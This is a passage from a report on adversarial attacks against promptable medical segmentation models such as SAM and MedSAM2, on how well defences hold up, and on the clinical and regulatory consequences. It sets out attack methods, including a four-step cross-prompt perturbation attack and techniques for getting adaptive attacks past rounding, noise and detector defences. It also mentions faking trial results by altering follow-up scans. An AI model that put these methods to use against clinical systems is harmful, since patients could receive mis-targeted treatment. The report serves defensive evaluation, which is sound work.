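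Under a PGD attack, the full network had a Dice of 69.5 on CT images of lung nodules, compared with 37.6 for an ordinary U-Net. On liver MRI, the scores were 48.8 and 21.8. The full network also scored slightly higher on clean images, with 87.3 against 86.7 on the lung nodules and 78.2 against 76.4 on the liver.

Most of this gain did not come from the wavelets. On thyroid ultrasound, the team added the components one at a time and measured the Dice under attack:

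- plain network: 40.6
- with a block that combines features at several scales: 50.2
- with noise during training as well: 62.8
- with the wavelet filter as well: 65.4

The filter therefore accounted for 2.6 of the 24.8 points gained, so placing it in front of an existing model would probably help little. Training with noise looks more promising but requires retraining the model. The researchers did not test either method on a promptable model.

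### Detecting attacked scans

A detector is meant to recognise an attacked scan so that the software can hold it back. Some detectors check whether the image's grain or frequency content is unusual for the scanner. Others check whether the scan's embedding lies far from those of ordinary scans. A third kind filters the scan slightly, runs the model again and raises an alarm if the mask changes a lot. This would be easy to add to a promptable model, but it requires a second run of the image encoder.

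SAM 2 offers another possible signal, the disagreement among its candidate masks when it is unsure. Gebremedhin and colleagues measured it with this formula:

disagreement = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of candidate masks

Disagreement among the model's candidate outlines was used to guide a distractor attack and was not tested there as a detector. It would flag doubtful outlines whatever their cause, which might be useful in itself. But the candidates also disagree when a prompt is ambiguous, so many alarms would come from good scans.

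False alarms are the main practical problem with detectors. Suppose one scan in 10,000 has been attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacked scans but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 scans, it would flag about 1,000 clean scans and 9 or 10 attacked ones, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The problem is worse if the detector checks slices separately. With 300 slices and a 1% false alarm rate per slice, about 95% of clean scans would trigger at least one alarm if the errors were independent. Neighbouring slices are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but keeping false alarms to 1% of scans could still require a per-slice rate of about 1 in 30,000.

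None of the defence studies discussed here measured a detector's false alarm rate on SAM, so a hospital would have to measure its own. This takes many scans, because even if 300 clean scans produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for a perturbation that both ruins the mask and keeps the detector's score low. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 study that Hanif and colleagues cite. Relying on a new detector that nobody has tried to bypass would be unwise.

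### Retraining on attacked images

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data, with the correct masks as their targets. Its objective contains one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: average over (x, p, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of Loss(f(x + δ, p), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, p for a prompt and y for the correct mask. The inner part searches for the worst perturbation for the current weights. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. The old perturbation may no longer be the worst for the new weights, so the search has to start again.

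Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD search takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training. An ordinary update runs the model once forwards and once backwards for each image, and the search adds ten more such runs. One pass through the 1.57 million image-mask pairs used for MedSAM would need about 17 million runs.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation even when a team retrains only the small mask decoder. With clean scans, the team can compute each image's embedding once and store it, but adversarial perturbations change as the decoder changes, so the large encoder has to run every time. The training attacks also have to cover both box and click prompts, since protection for one may not carry over to the other.

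Hanif and colleagues tried adversarial training on two 3D networks, UNETR and UNETR++, using the abdominal CT scans from Synapse. Their version trains on VAFA perturbations instead of pixel perturbations. Its training objective combines the Dice loss on the clean scan, the Dice loss on the attacked scan, and a penalty for differences between the frequency content of the two outputs. The table gives mean Dice, including the background. The PGD budget was 4/255, and every attack ran for 20 steps.

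| Network | Trained on | Clean | Under PGD | Under VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | Clean scans | 74.3 | 62.7 | 32.2 |
| UNETR | PGD scans | 73.5 | 65.5 | 42.5 |
| UNETR | Clean and VAFA scans, with the penalty | 75.7 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| UNETR++ | Clean scans | 84.7 | 77.5 | 45.3 |
| UNETR++ | PGD scans | 75.4 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
| UNETR++ | Clean and VAFA scans, with the penalty | 82.7 | 70.6 | 78.2 |

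Training on VAFA protected strongly against VAFA and lowered scores on clean scans by at most 2 points. Training on PGD left both networks very vulnerable to VAFA, so a defence that works against a pixel attack can still fail against a frequency attack.

The paper lists the ordinary networks in a separate table, so it is easy to miss that the ordinary UNETR++ scored 77.5 under PGD, higher than either adversarially trained version. Either kind of adversarial training raised UNETR's score under PGD by only about 3 points. The training therefore helped almost entirely against the frequency attack. Neither network takes a prompt, and both are far smaller than SAM's largest version.

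Retraining a large model on attacked images can also make it less accurate on clean ones. Long and colleagues retrained nearly all 93.7 million weights of a SAM model on attacked photographs, following MedSAM's training procedure. On clean photographs from VOC, a standard set of everyday scenes, the IoU with box prompts fell from 87.1 to 38.2. On SA-1B, SAM's own training collection, it fell from 94.0 to 8.6. Training on a much larger set would presumably do less harm, but it would take far more computation.

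### Changing only a few weights

Keeping nearly all of the model fixed during retraining takes less computation. *ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to alter photographs so that they raised SAM's loss but still looked natural. Some of the altered photographs have less contrast between the object and its background. *ASAM* then retrained only the output token, a small learned vector in SAM's mask decoder.

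ASAM's tuning made SAM slightly better on clean images. According to the *Supplementary Material for ASAM* (2024), average IoU on five datasets rose from 73.2 to 74.5 for the smallest SAM, from 75.6 to 76.2 for the middle-sized one and from 76.2 to 76.5 for the largest. The choice of weights to tune matters, because tuning the whole decoder of the smallest SAM instead lowered its average to 69.9, and tuning the whole model lowered it to 67.5.

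ASAM is a way to improve accuracy, despite the "adversarial tuning" in its full name, and its developers report no scores on attacked images. It would probably give little protection, because it has the same image encoder as SAM. A perturbation computed on public SAM would damage ASAM's embedding exactly as much as SAM's.

Robust SAM, by Long and colleagues (2025), was built as a defence, and it begins with a new attack. To make one perturbation work against both clicks and boxes, the team looked for the parts of the embedding that both depend on:

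1. Run SAM's encoder on the image to get the embedding, which consists of separate feature maps called channels.
2. Set one channel to zero, run the decoder with a click and then with a box, and record how much each output changes. Repeat this for every channel.
3. Take the five channels that matter most for the click and the five that matter most for the box, and keep those on both lists.
4. Search for a perturbation that pushes these channels towards the negative of their original values.

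With 20 steps and a budget of 16/255, the new attack succeeded against both box and click prompts on 75.6% of SA-1B images, compared with 44.5% for an attack aimed at boxes and 3.3% for one aimed at clicks. It was weaker against SAM 2, with a success rate of 36.9%. When the budget was reduced to 8/255, its success rates on SA-1B fell to 36.2% for SAM and 19.1% for SAM 2.

The defence changes only the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder. The team splits their weight matrix W into three:

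W = U P Vᵀ

The matrix V picks out patterns in the incoming features, and U turns each pattern into output features. P is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, set how strongly each pattern affects the output. Training adjusts only the singular values, 512 in all. If a perturbation reaches the mask mainly through certain patterns, training can weaken those patterns without changing what the others represent.

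Long and colleagues trained these parameters on attacked VOC photographs, then tested the model on other attacked photographs and on clean ones. Each cell shows the IoU, out of 100, for SAM first and Robust SAM second.

| Test images | Click attack | Box attack | Cross-prompt attack | Clean, click | Clean, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 29.5 → 50.8 | 16.9 → 39.5 | 6.4 → 35.0 | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 |
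| COCO | 26.9 → 47.1 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 5.9 → 29.6 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 |
| SA-1B | 23.7 → 52.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 | 8.1 → 36.0 | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 |
| DAVIS | 30.1 → 52.7 | 18.3 → 40.2 | 7.5 → 37.9 | not reported | not reported |

The gains under attack are large and carry over to datasets not used in training. Training was also 3.5 times as fast as retraining the whole model, at 11.5 images per second against 3.3. This speedup is modest given that the method trains about 180,000 times fewer parameters, because every image still has to pass through the full encoder.

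Clean accuracy with boxes fell by 6 to 20 points, a serious drawback for medical versions of SAM, which mostly take boxes. On VOC, the model loses an average of 6.2 points on clean images and gains 28.6 on images with a cross-prompt attack, so overall accuracy improves only if attackers alter more than about 18% of the images. On SA-1B, they would have to alter more than about 42%. These percentages are rough because the paper does not separate the attacked scores by prompt, but a hospital is unlikely to face attacks on anywhere near that share of its images.

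Long and colleagues describe a fixed set of attacked images and do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations for the defended model. If they did not, the scores measure how well Robust SAM resists perturbations made for a different model, which is a much easier test.

### Weak attacks and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the defence. A defence tested only against other attacks can look good merely because those attacks no longer fit the model.

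Suppose a cleaning step rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. It gives PGD no direction to move in, so the mask stays intact and the model appears robust. But a perturbation that raises a pixel from 100 to 105 changes its rounded value from 96 to 112. The defence has turned a change of 5 levels into a change of 16, which makes the attack stronger.

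An adaptive attack is easy to build. If the defence includes a rounding step, the attacker runs it normally in the forward direction but ignores it when calculating the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The attacker can handle an image generator used as a filter in a similar way. To calculate gradients through Stable Diffusion, ASAM replaced the derivative of the whole denoising process with a constant.

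The random crops with which Croce and Hein overcame SAM's multi-crop setting were an early adaptive attack of this sort.

Robust SAM is the best documented case for a promptable model. Gebremedhin and colleagues rebuilt it on the largest SAM 2.1, adjusting only the singular values in the last block of the image encoder. They trained a separate version for each budget, using 15 epochs of cross-prompt attacks on 5,000 videos. They then recomputed their distractor attack against the defended model.

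They also tested a defence that needs no training. It ranks the frames in SAM 2's memory by the model's confidence in them and multiplies each frame's influence by a factor from 0.75 for the lowest-ranked to 1.25 for the highest-ranked. The table gives tracking quality, which was 0.836 on clean videos.

| Defence | Attack on every frame, 8/255 | Attack on first frame only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.076 |
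| Memory weighting | 0.476 | 0.101 |
| Robust SAM | 0.515 | 0.129 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 |

Robust SAM recovered about 23% of the lost quality when the attack covered every frame and about 7% when it covered only the first. Adding the memory weighting hardly helped. With both defences, SAM 2.1 still returned an empty mask on 55% of frames after the first-frame attack.

The attack being adaptive may not explain all of this failure. The defence was trained on cross-prompt attacks and then faced a distractor attack, and the study does not report how the defended model did against perturbations made for the undefended model, or how it scored on clean videos. Still, the improvements of 20 to 30 points in the original paper did not hold under a stronger test. For MedSAM2, the first-frame result is the more worrying one, because its first frame is the slice with the user's box.

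Switching to a modified version of SAM 2 is not a reliable defence either. Gebremedhin and colleagues computed perturbations on SAM 2.1 and four trackers built on it, then applied each perturbation to the other models. Some of these trackers have extra protection against distractors or bad memories. Tracking quality fell to between 0.076 and 0.192 when they altered only the first frame, and to between 0.447 and 0.642 when they altered all frames.

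For SAM 3, Wang and colleagues report that combining the results of several prompts and smoothing them across video frames gave only limited recovery, as did retraining the output layers. None of the three methods repairs the damaged image features.

### A checklist for reading a defence paper

The wavelet study by Lu and colleagues is a useful test case because its results look excellent. The team combined its network with adversarial training and reported a Dice of 87.1 on attacked lung nodules, compared with 87.3 without any attack before the adversarial training.

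| Question | Wavelet study | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper give the budget and number of steps? | No. It says that PGD used a "standard step size and budget" | Nobody can tell how hard the test was |
| Did the team compute the attack on the defended model? | It does not say so clearly, and it describes no attack designed around the defence | The scores may overstate the protection |
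| Does the damage grow with the budget? | The paper reports one fixed setting for each attack | A failed search would go unnoticed |
| Did the test include a kind of attack that was not used in training? | Only before adversarial training, when the network scored 71.8 under a frequency attack | The 87.1 may not hold for frequency attacks |
| Is there a clean score for the final model? | Not for the adversarially trained version | The cost in accuracy is unknown |
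| Are the attacked scores plausible? | The attack cost 0.2 points, less than random noise cost most 3D networks in the volumetric benchmark | The attack was probably too weak |
| Which part of the method does the work? | Mostly the training noise and the multi-scale block | The wavelet filter alone is not a proven defence |
| Do the numbers agree with each other? | The text attributes one set of results to thyroid ultrasound and the table to lung CT. One rival network has the same Dice and IoU, 39.6, which is almost impossible | Other entries may be wrong too |
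| Does the test match the intended use? | The network takes no prompt, and the CT images are small crops around each nodule | The results say little about SAM on whole slices |

The implausibly small loss is the most important warning. An ordinary U-Net scored 76.3 after the same adversarial training, so the attack could still damage other networks, and the wavelet network may be somewhat more robust. Rerunning PGD on the final model with at least 100 steps and a budget large enough to ruin the image would show whether a flawed attack explains the small loss.

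## Estimating what a wrong mask does to a patient

A defence that recovers ten Dice points may prevent serious harm to a patient or make no difference. The outcome depends on where the errors lie and how the hospital uses the mask, and Dice is a poor measure of either.

### One score, several kinds of harm

Consider a spherical tumour with a radius of 10 mm and a volume of about 4 mL. A mask that is 2 mm too small all round has a radius of 8 mm and contains 0.8³ = 0.51 of the tumour, so almost half the volume is missing. The whole mask lies inside the tumour, which gives

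Dice = 2 × 0.51 / (1 + 0.51) = 0.68

A mask of exactly the right size that sits 4.4 mm to one side also has a Dice of 0.68. Software that tracks tumour volume would still measure the correct volume, but a needle aimed at the mask's centre would miss the tumour's centre by 4.4 mm. A mask 2 mm too large scores 0.73. A mask 2 mm too small scores 0.96 on a sphere the size of a liver (1,500 mL), so a pass mark that suits one organ may not suit another.

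Dice is even less useful for a small lesion inside a large organ. Suppose a model outlines a 1,500 mL liver perfectly except for a 4 mL tumour, which it leaves out. The liver's Dice is 2 × 1,496 / (1,500 + 1,496) = 0.999, which is nearly perfect despite the missed tumour. A tester therefore has to score lesions separately from organs and count how many the model finds.

### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners add a margin around the tumour outline to allow for movement and imprecise positioning. With a 5 mm margin, the undersized mask above still leads to a treated sphere of 13 mm radius. This covers the whole tumour if the patient lies perfectly still, but leaves only 3 mm for movement.

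In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) made automated prostate plans and deliberately entered 3 mm margins in some of them, where the protocol required 4 to 6 mm. These plans met their dose targets on the outlines used to build them. On the correct outlines, the dose that reached at least 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose), below the required 57 Gy. For the pelvic lymph nodes, it fell from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy. The targets here include the margin, so the cancer itself may have been better covered. Still, a plan built on a wrong mask can pass every check that uses the same mask.

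Researchers estimate the effect on a cure with a model of tumour control probability (TCP). Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, used this one:

EUD = (Σ vᵢ Dᵢᵃ)^(1/a)

TCP = 1 / (1 + (61.69 / EUD)^(4 × 3.38))

Here vᵢ is the share of the tumour that receives dose Dᵢ, and a is −8. Because a is negative, underdosed parts weigh heavily in the equivalent uniform dose (EUD). If the whole tumour receives 70 Gy, the model predicts control in 85% of patients. If a tenth of it receives only 50 Gy and the rest 70 Gy, the average dose is still 68 Gy, but the EUD drops to 62.8 Gy and predicted control to 56%.

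Chen and colleagues had four physicians outline nasopharyngeal tumours in 12 patients. They built a treatment plan from each set of outlines and evaluated it against reference outlines agreed on by three senior experts. The share of the target that received the full dose fell by about 8% to 11% on average. Modelled tumour control fell by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points, and by 17.8 points in the worst case. These losses occurred even though the physicians' tumour outlines were much larger than the reference on average.

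The volume difference between a physician's outline and the reference correlated well with the change in tumour control (0.70), while Dice correlated weakly or not at all. This is probably because the volume difference has a sign, while Dice does not distinguish errors inside the tumour from errors outside it. The correlation also held for another patient, whose tumour ten oncologists outlined, but one patient is weak evidence, and the model does not account for chemotherapy.

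For healthy organs, the effect of a wrong outline on dose depends mostly on the organ's distance from the target. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic outlines with the clinically edited versions in 287 head and neck plans. In one patient, the two brain outlines had a Dice of 0.99, but the maximum dose differed by 8 Gy. In another, the cochlea outlines had a Dice of only 0.61, but the doses differed by 0.3 Gy because the whole cochlea lay in a region of low dose.

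Only 229 of the 4,995 pairs of outlines differed in dose by 2 Gy or more, and 223 of those organs lay within 2.5 cm of the target. The pattern was weaker in plans from four other institutions, where 32 of the 53 organs with such a difference lay that close. Both figures probably understate the harm an attack could do, because clinicians had left more than half of the automatic outlines unchanged, and any error they overlooked counts as perfect agreement.

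Outline errors change the dose most in small organs. In *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation*, automatic outlines changed the near-maximum dose to the tear glands by 25% to 143% on average, depending on the model, and the dose to most other organs in the brain by 1% to 12%.

SAM-based models are being studied for adaptive radiotherapy, in which the team redraws the tumour on a new scan before a session. In *SAM2-Aug*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SAM 2 on scans from liver cancer patients, for use with treatment machines that have a built-in MRI scanner. Their model receives a box on the new scan and the patient's earlier scan and tumour mask. During training, they randomly resized the boxes by up to 5 pixels and shrank or thickened the earlier masks to make the model tolerate imperfect prompts.

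The mean Dice was 0.86 for liver tumours, 0.89 for other abdominal tumours and 0.90 for brain tumours. The last two types were not used in training. These are good scores for tumours, but a mask that lies wholly inside the tumour and misses a quarter of its volume also has a Dice of 0.86. The earlier mask might help under attack, because it gives the model a location that a perturbed new scan can't change, but it could also carry one session's mistake into the next.

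### Tumour measurements and surgical guidance

Most cancer drug trials judge solid tumours by RECIST 1.1, a set of rules based on the sum of tumour diameters. A 30% fall in the sum counts as a response. A rise of 20% that is also at least 5 mm counts as progression, as does any new lesion. If the model draws the outline of an unchanged 20 mm tumour 3 mm inside its true edge, the tumour appears to measure 14 mm and the patient seems to have responded. If the model misses a new 4 mL lesion, the trial could record progression as stable disease.

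An error that stays the same from scan to scan does less damage than one that changes. Suppose a tumour grows from 20 to 24 mm in diameter, which raises its volume by 73%. If both masks are 2 mm too small all round, the measurements are 16 and 20 mm, and the growth is still obvious. If only the later mask is too small, both measurements are 20 mm and the tumour seems not to have grown. Someone who wanted to fake a drug's success would therefore need to alter only the follow-up scans.

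The radiologist may not correct a wrong volume either. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a patient whose radiologist compared nine examinations one after another and concluded that the disease was stable. A direct comparison of the second and eighth visits clearly showed progression. The article attributes the missed progression to anchoring, the tendency to confirm the previous measurement. This is a single illustrative case, but a wrong volume on the screen could well act as an anchor in the same way.

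In surgery, the side the error falls on matters most. Doctors who destroy a liver tumour with a heated needle usually aim to treat at least 5 mm of tissue beyond its edge. With the mask that is 2 mm too small, they would treat only 3 mm. With the mask shifted by 4.4 mm, which has the same Dice, they would treat only 0.6 mm on one side. These figures come from geometry, not clinical evidence, and errors in placing the needle would add to the mask error.

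| Use | Most harmful error | What to report besides Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, tumour | Part of the tumour lies outside the mask | Dose to the true tumour under a plan built on the wrong mask; volume error with its sign |
| Radiotherapy, healthy organs | Errors close to the target | Dose change for organs within about 2.5 cm |
| Tumour size over time | Error that differs between scans; missed lesion | Error in the change of diameter or volume; share of lesions found |
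| Surgery or needle treatment | Error next to a vessel or on the side where the margin is thin | Largest distance in mm on that side; shift of the mask's centre |

### Obvious and plausible failures

How plausible a wrong mask looks depends on what the clinician expects to see. An empty mask is an obvious failure if the target is a kidney or a liver, but in a search for liver lesions it is an ordinary result that means none were found.

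The published attacks mostly produce obvious failures, because most of them search for the largest possible drop in overlap. The strongest attack on SAMed reduced its Dice score to about 5 out of 100 on abdominal CT, which is too low for a subtle error. That these failures would be obvious is an inference from the scores, since none of the attack papers discussed so far includes clinicians' judgments of which masks they would have accepted.

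The distractor attack on SAM 2.1 gives a rough breakdown of wrong masks, though on ordinary videos. The version that altered only the first frame did the most damage, despite having half the budget, and left 75% of the masks empty or entirely off target. The version that altered every frame did this to only 27% of the masks, but tracking quality still halved, so many of the remaining masks must have been partly wrong. These remaining masks had an average overlap of about 0.57, against 0.84 on clean videos. The attack that does less damage overall may therefore be more dangerous for a patient, and a tester who examines only the attack with the lowest score would miss it.

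An ordinary transfer attack reduced SAMed's average Dice score to 41, which could mean that every mask is half wrong or that more than half are empty and the rest are good. The tester should therefore count three groups: masks within clinical tolerance, obvious failures, and wrong masks that a clinician might accept. Showing a sample to clinicians is the only reliable way to tell the last two groups apart.

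### Do clinicians correct wrong outlines?

Hospitals often answer worries about wrong masks by pointing out that a doctor reviews each one. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested this safeguard with 13 physicians and scans from bladder cancer patients. They picked 13 parts of the target outline where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and established the true position from nearby landmarks. Each physician then corrected both algorithms' outlines and a simple copy of the earlier outline, without knowing which was which.

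After physicians corrected the outlines, 70% of the original error remained on average, so an outline that started 10 mm off ended about 7 mm off. The best physician left 43% of the error, and one removed none of it on average. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than beginners.

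This is the best evidence available here because the errors came from real algorithms and the workflow was realistic. But all the physicians worked at one hospital, and the team chose only places where the algorithms disagreed badly. The target also includes tissue that only might contain cancer, so its edge is harder to see than a kidney's, and clinicians may correct ordinary organs better.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists drew outlines for 15 prostate patients, first by hand and later by editing AI outlines. The Dice score between their prostate outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the AI. Compared with an expert consensus, however, the edited outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no better than the manual ones. Agreement between reviewers is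 therefore weak evidence of accuracy when both start from the same outline.

By contrast, in an older study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, four oncologists judged 96 structures and accepted edited automatic outlines about as often as manual ones. The difference was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate bias.

A low number of edits is equally ambiguous. In *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of automatic outlines for cervical cancer, experts edited an average of 0.4 slices per patient and junior doctors 1.7. The paper presents this as a sign of high accuracy, which is probably partly right, but reviewers who trust a model too much would also make few edits.

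If an attack leaves a model confidently wrong, showing reviewers the model's uncertainty may steer them away from the errors. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists edited prostate and rectum outlines with the help of colour maps of uncertainty. They changed 50% fewer voxels in the regions where the model was most certain. The study can't show whether the skipped edits mattered, because it compared the edits with the model's outlines and not with outlines known to be correct.

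### Planted errors and wrong advice

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly put faulty treatment plans into a department's weekly peer review, and the reviewers caught 55% of the clinically significant ones. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues deleted ten slices from a target outline, and none of the physicists noticed in the main round of tests. Only four physicists took part, and they were not used to checking outlines, so the result is weak evidence about how oncologists would do.

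Reviewers who look for errors can also flag too many correct plans. In the prostate study by Court and colleagues, two of five physicists missed every wrong margin, while the other three caught them all but also flagged 37% to 87% of the correct plans. Checklists help somewhat. According to *Development and validation of a checklist*, using one raised the share of physicists who noticed that the target coverage did not match the prescription from 50% to 100%, but raised the share of residents only from 0% to 17%.

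Wrong AI advice also changes diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers reported normal findings. Both experiments tested diagnosis rather than outlining, and experience protected readers much more in the aneurysm study.

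### The mammogram study

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) asked whether radiologists can recognise the altered image itself. They trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from others. The altered images reversed an AI classifier's diagnosis in 251 of the 363 cases it had first got right.

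Five breast radiologists then labelled 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and labelled 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
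| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Some readers were worse at telling altered images from real ones than the paper's headline range of 29% to 71% suggests. The least experienced reader flagged 44% of the altered images but also 39% of the real ones, which is close to guessing. Training helped two readers spot altered images, but one of them then also flagged half of the real ones.

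The readers knew they were judging authenticity, and half the images were fake, so detection would probably be lower in a busy clinic. But they saw the images at reduced resolution and lacked the earlier scans and patient notes that might expose a fake in practice.

These rates also don't apply directly to an adversarial perturbation, because the networks changed the anatomy shown in the images. A perturbed CT slice still shows the tumour where it is, so a clinician has the information needed to notice a bad mask. The results on correcting outlines are therefore a better guide than the mammogram study to how a perturbed scan would affect a patient.

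### Combining the mask error with the review

A tester can combine the two in a rough estimate. If clinicians leave 70% of an error uncorrected, a tumour mask that is 2 mm too small ends up 1.4 mm too small, and it misses 36% of the 10 mm tumour's volume instead of 49%. With corrections by the best physician in the bladder study, it would miss 24%.

The 70% figure comes from errors much larger than 2 mm, and clinicians may not correct small ones at all. Rogowski and colleagues, for instance, told their oncologists to treat deviations under 1 mm on the prostate and under 2 mm on the rectum as negligible. A hospital can measure its own figure by shifting or shrinking a few dozen good outlines by known amounts, mixing them with unaltered ones, and recording how much of each error its clinicians remove.

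## Deciding whether and how to use the model in a clinic

Clinicians who review a wrong outline correct only part of the error, so a hospital has to decide what other checks to make before using the model's outlines in patient care. That decision depends partly on how the hospital got the model. A company must show a regulator how well its contouring software performs before selling it, whereas anyone can download SAM's weights and run them on a scan.

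### Cleared devices and research tools at the end of 2026

Promptable models appear in public records mostly as research tools. The main US record is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI devices that companies are allowed to sell. It includes many segmentation products, such as a Brainlab radiotherapy package with a tumour segmentation tool. The FDA says the list is incomplete and that it finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. It plans to look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like SAM. A search of the list therefore can't rule out that a promptable model has been cleared.

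Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, links 14 of more than 1,500 cleared AI devices to foundation models in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). It relied on FDA summaries, research papers and press releases. None of the 14 is described as a promptable segmentation model. This is weak evidence that no cleared device uses one, because makers often describe new designs as "deep learning" to make their products look similar to older ones. Only two of the FDA summaries contain the term "foundation model". The count of 14 may also be too high, since Innolitics notes that one of them, Paige Prostate, runs on an older design.

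Cleared contouring software usually has a narrow task. Seg Pro V3, cleared in January 2026, outlines normal organs for radiotherapy. According to its entry in the Innolitics device database, clinicians should not use the output without review or use it to detect lesions. A kidney planning program in the same database outlines four kidney structures automatically, but the user must outline any mass by hand.

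Some FDA-cleared software outlines tumours, including a semi-automated program from Cercare Medical (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Segmentation Module for Brain MRI*). The program's average Dice score on 100 patients was 0.82, according to AuntMinnie's *Cercare Medical gets FDA clearance for brain tumor segmentation AI*. If a mask with that score lies entirely inside the tumour, it misses about 30% of the tumour's volume.

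Radiotherapy researchers are still working out what promptable models are good for. In an abstract from the 2026 meeting of the European radiotherapy society, ESTRO (2026), a team tested SAM 2, MedSAM2 and nnInteractive (a promptable model based on a U-Net instead of SAM) on 580 tumour outlines from five institutions, with prompts ranging from a single click to masks on three slices. In another ESTRO abstract, three oncologists tried nnInteractive on 25 tumours from routine practice, and the team described the clinical usefulness of such models in radiotherapy planning as unclear.

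Licences are a smaller obstacle. Meta released SAM and SAM 2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and gives no warranty. SAM 3 has its own licence with more conditions. Medical versions add further terms, so a hospital should read the licence of the exact file it downloads.

### What the rules require on adversarial inputs

Most contouring software enters the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared Seg Pro V3 this way. Since 2023, US law has required makers of network-connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the software components. The FDA's final guidance on device cybersecurity also recommends threat modelling, which means working out who could attack the device and how.

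The FDA addresses adversarial inputs more directly in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which lists model evasion, another name for adversarial attacks, among the threats a device maker should consider. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. Its recommendations would not be binding even in the final version.

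The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a maker agrees with the FDA in advance how it may later change an AI model. GE HealthCare's contouring software received clearance with such a plan in June 2026 (*FDA Clears GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0*, Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026). The maker can then change the model as agreed without a new clearance, but an attack test covers only the version tested. A hospital should ask the maker to announce every model update so that the hospital can repeat its tests.

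In the EU, the AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it under the device regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment currently falls into class IIa or higher, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, and devices in those classes normally need such an assessment. Commercial software that outlines tumours for treatment would therefore normally be high-risk.

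The European Commission's *Article 15* requires makers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use and protect the system against cyberattacks. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. It does not specify which attacks to test, how strong they should be or what result counts as a pass. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

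The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

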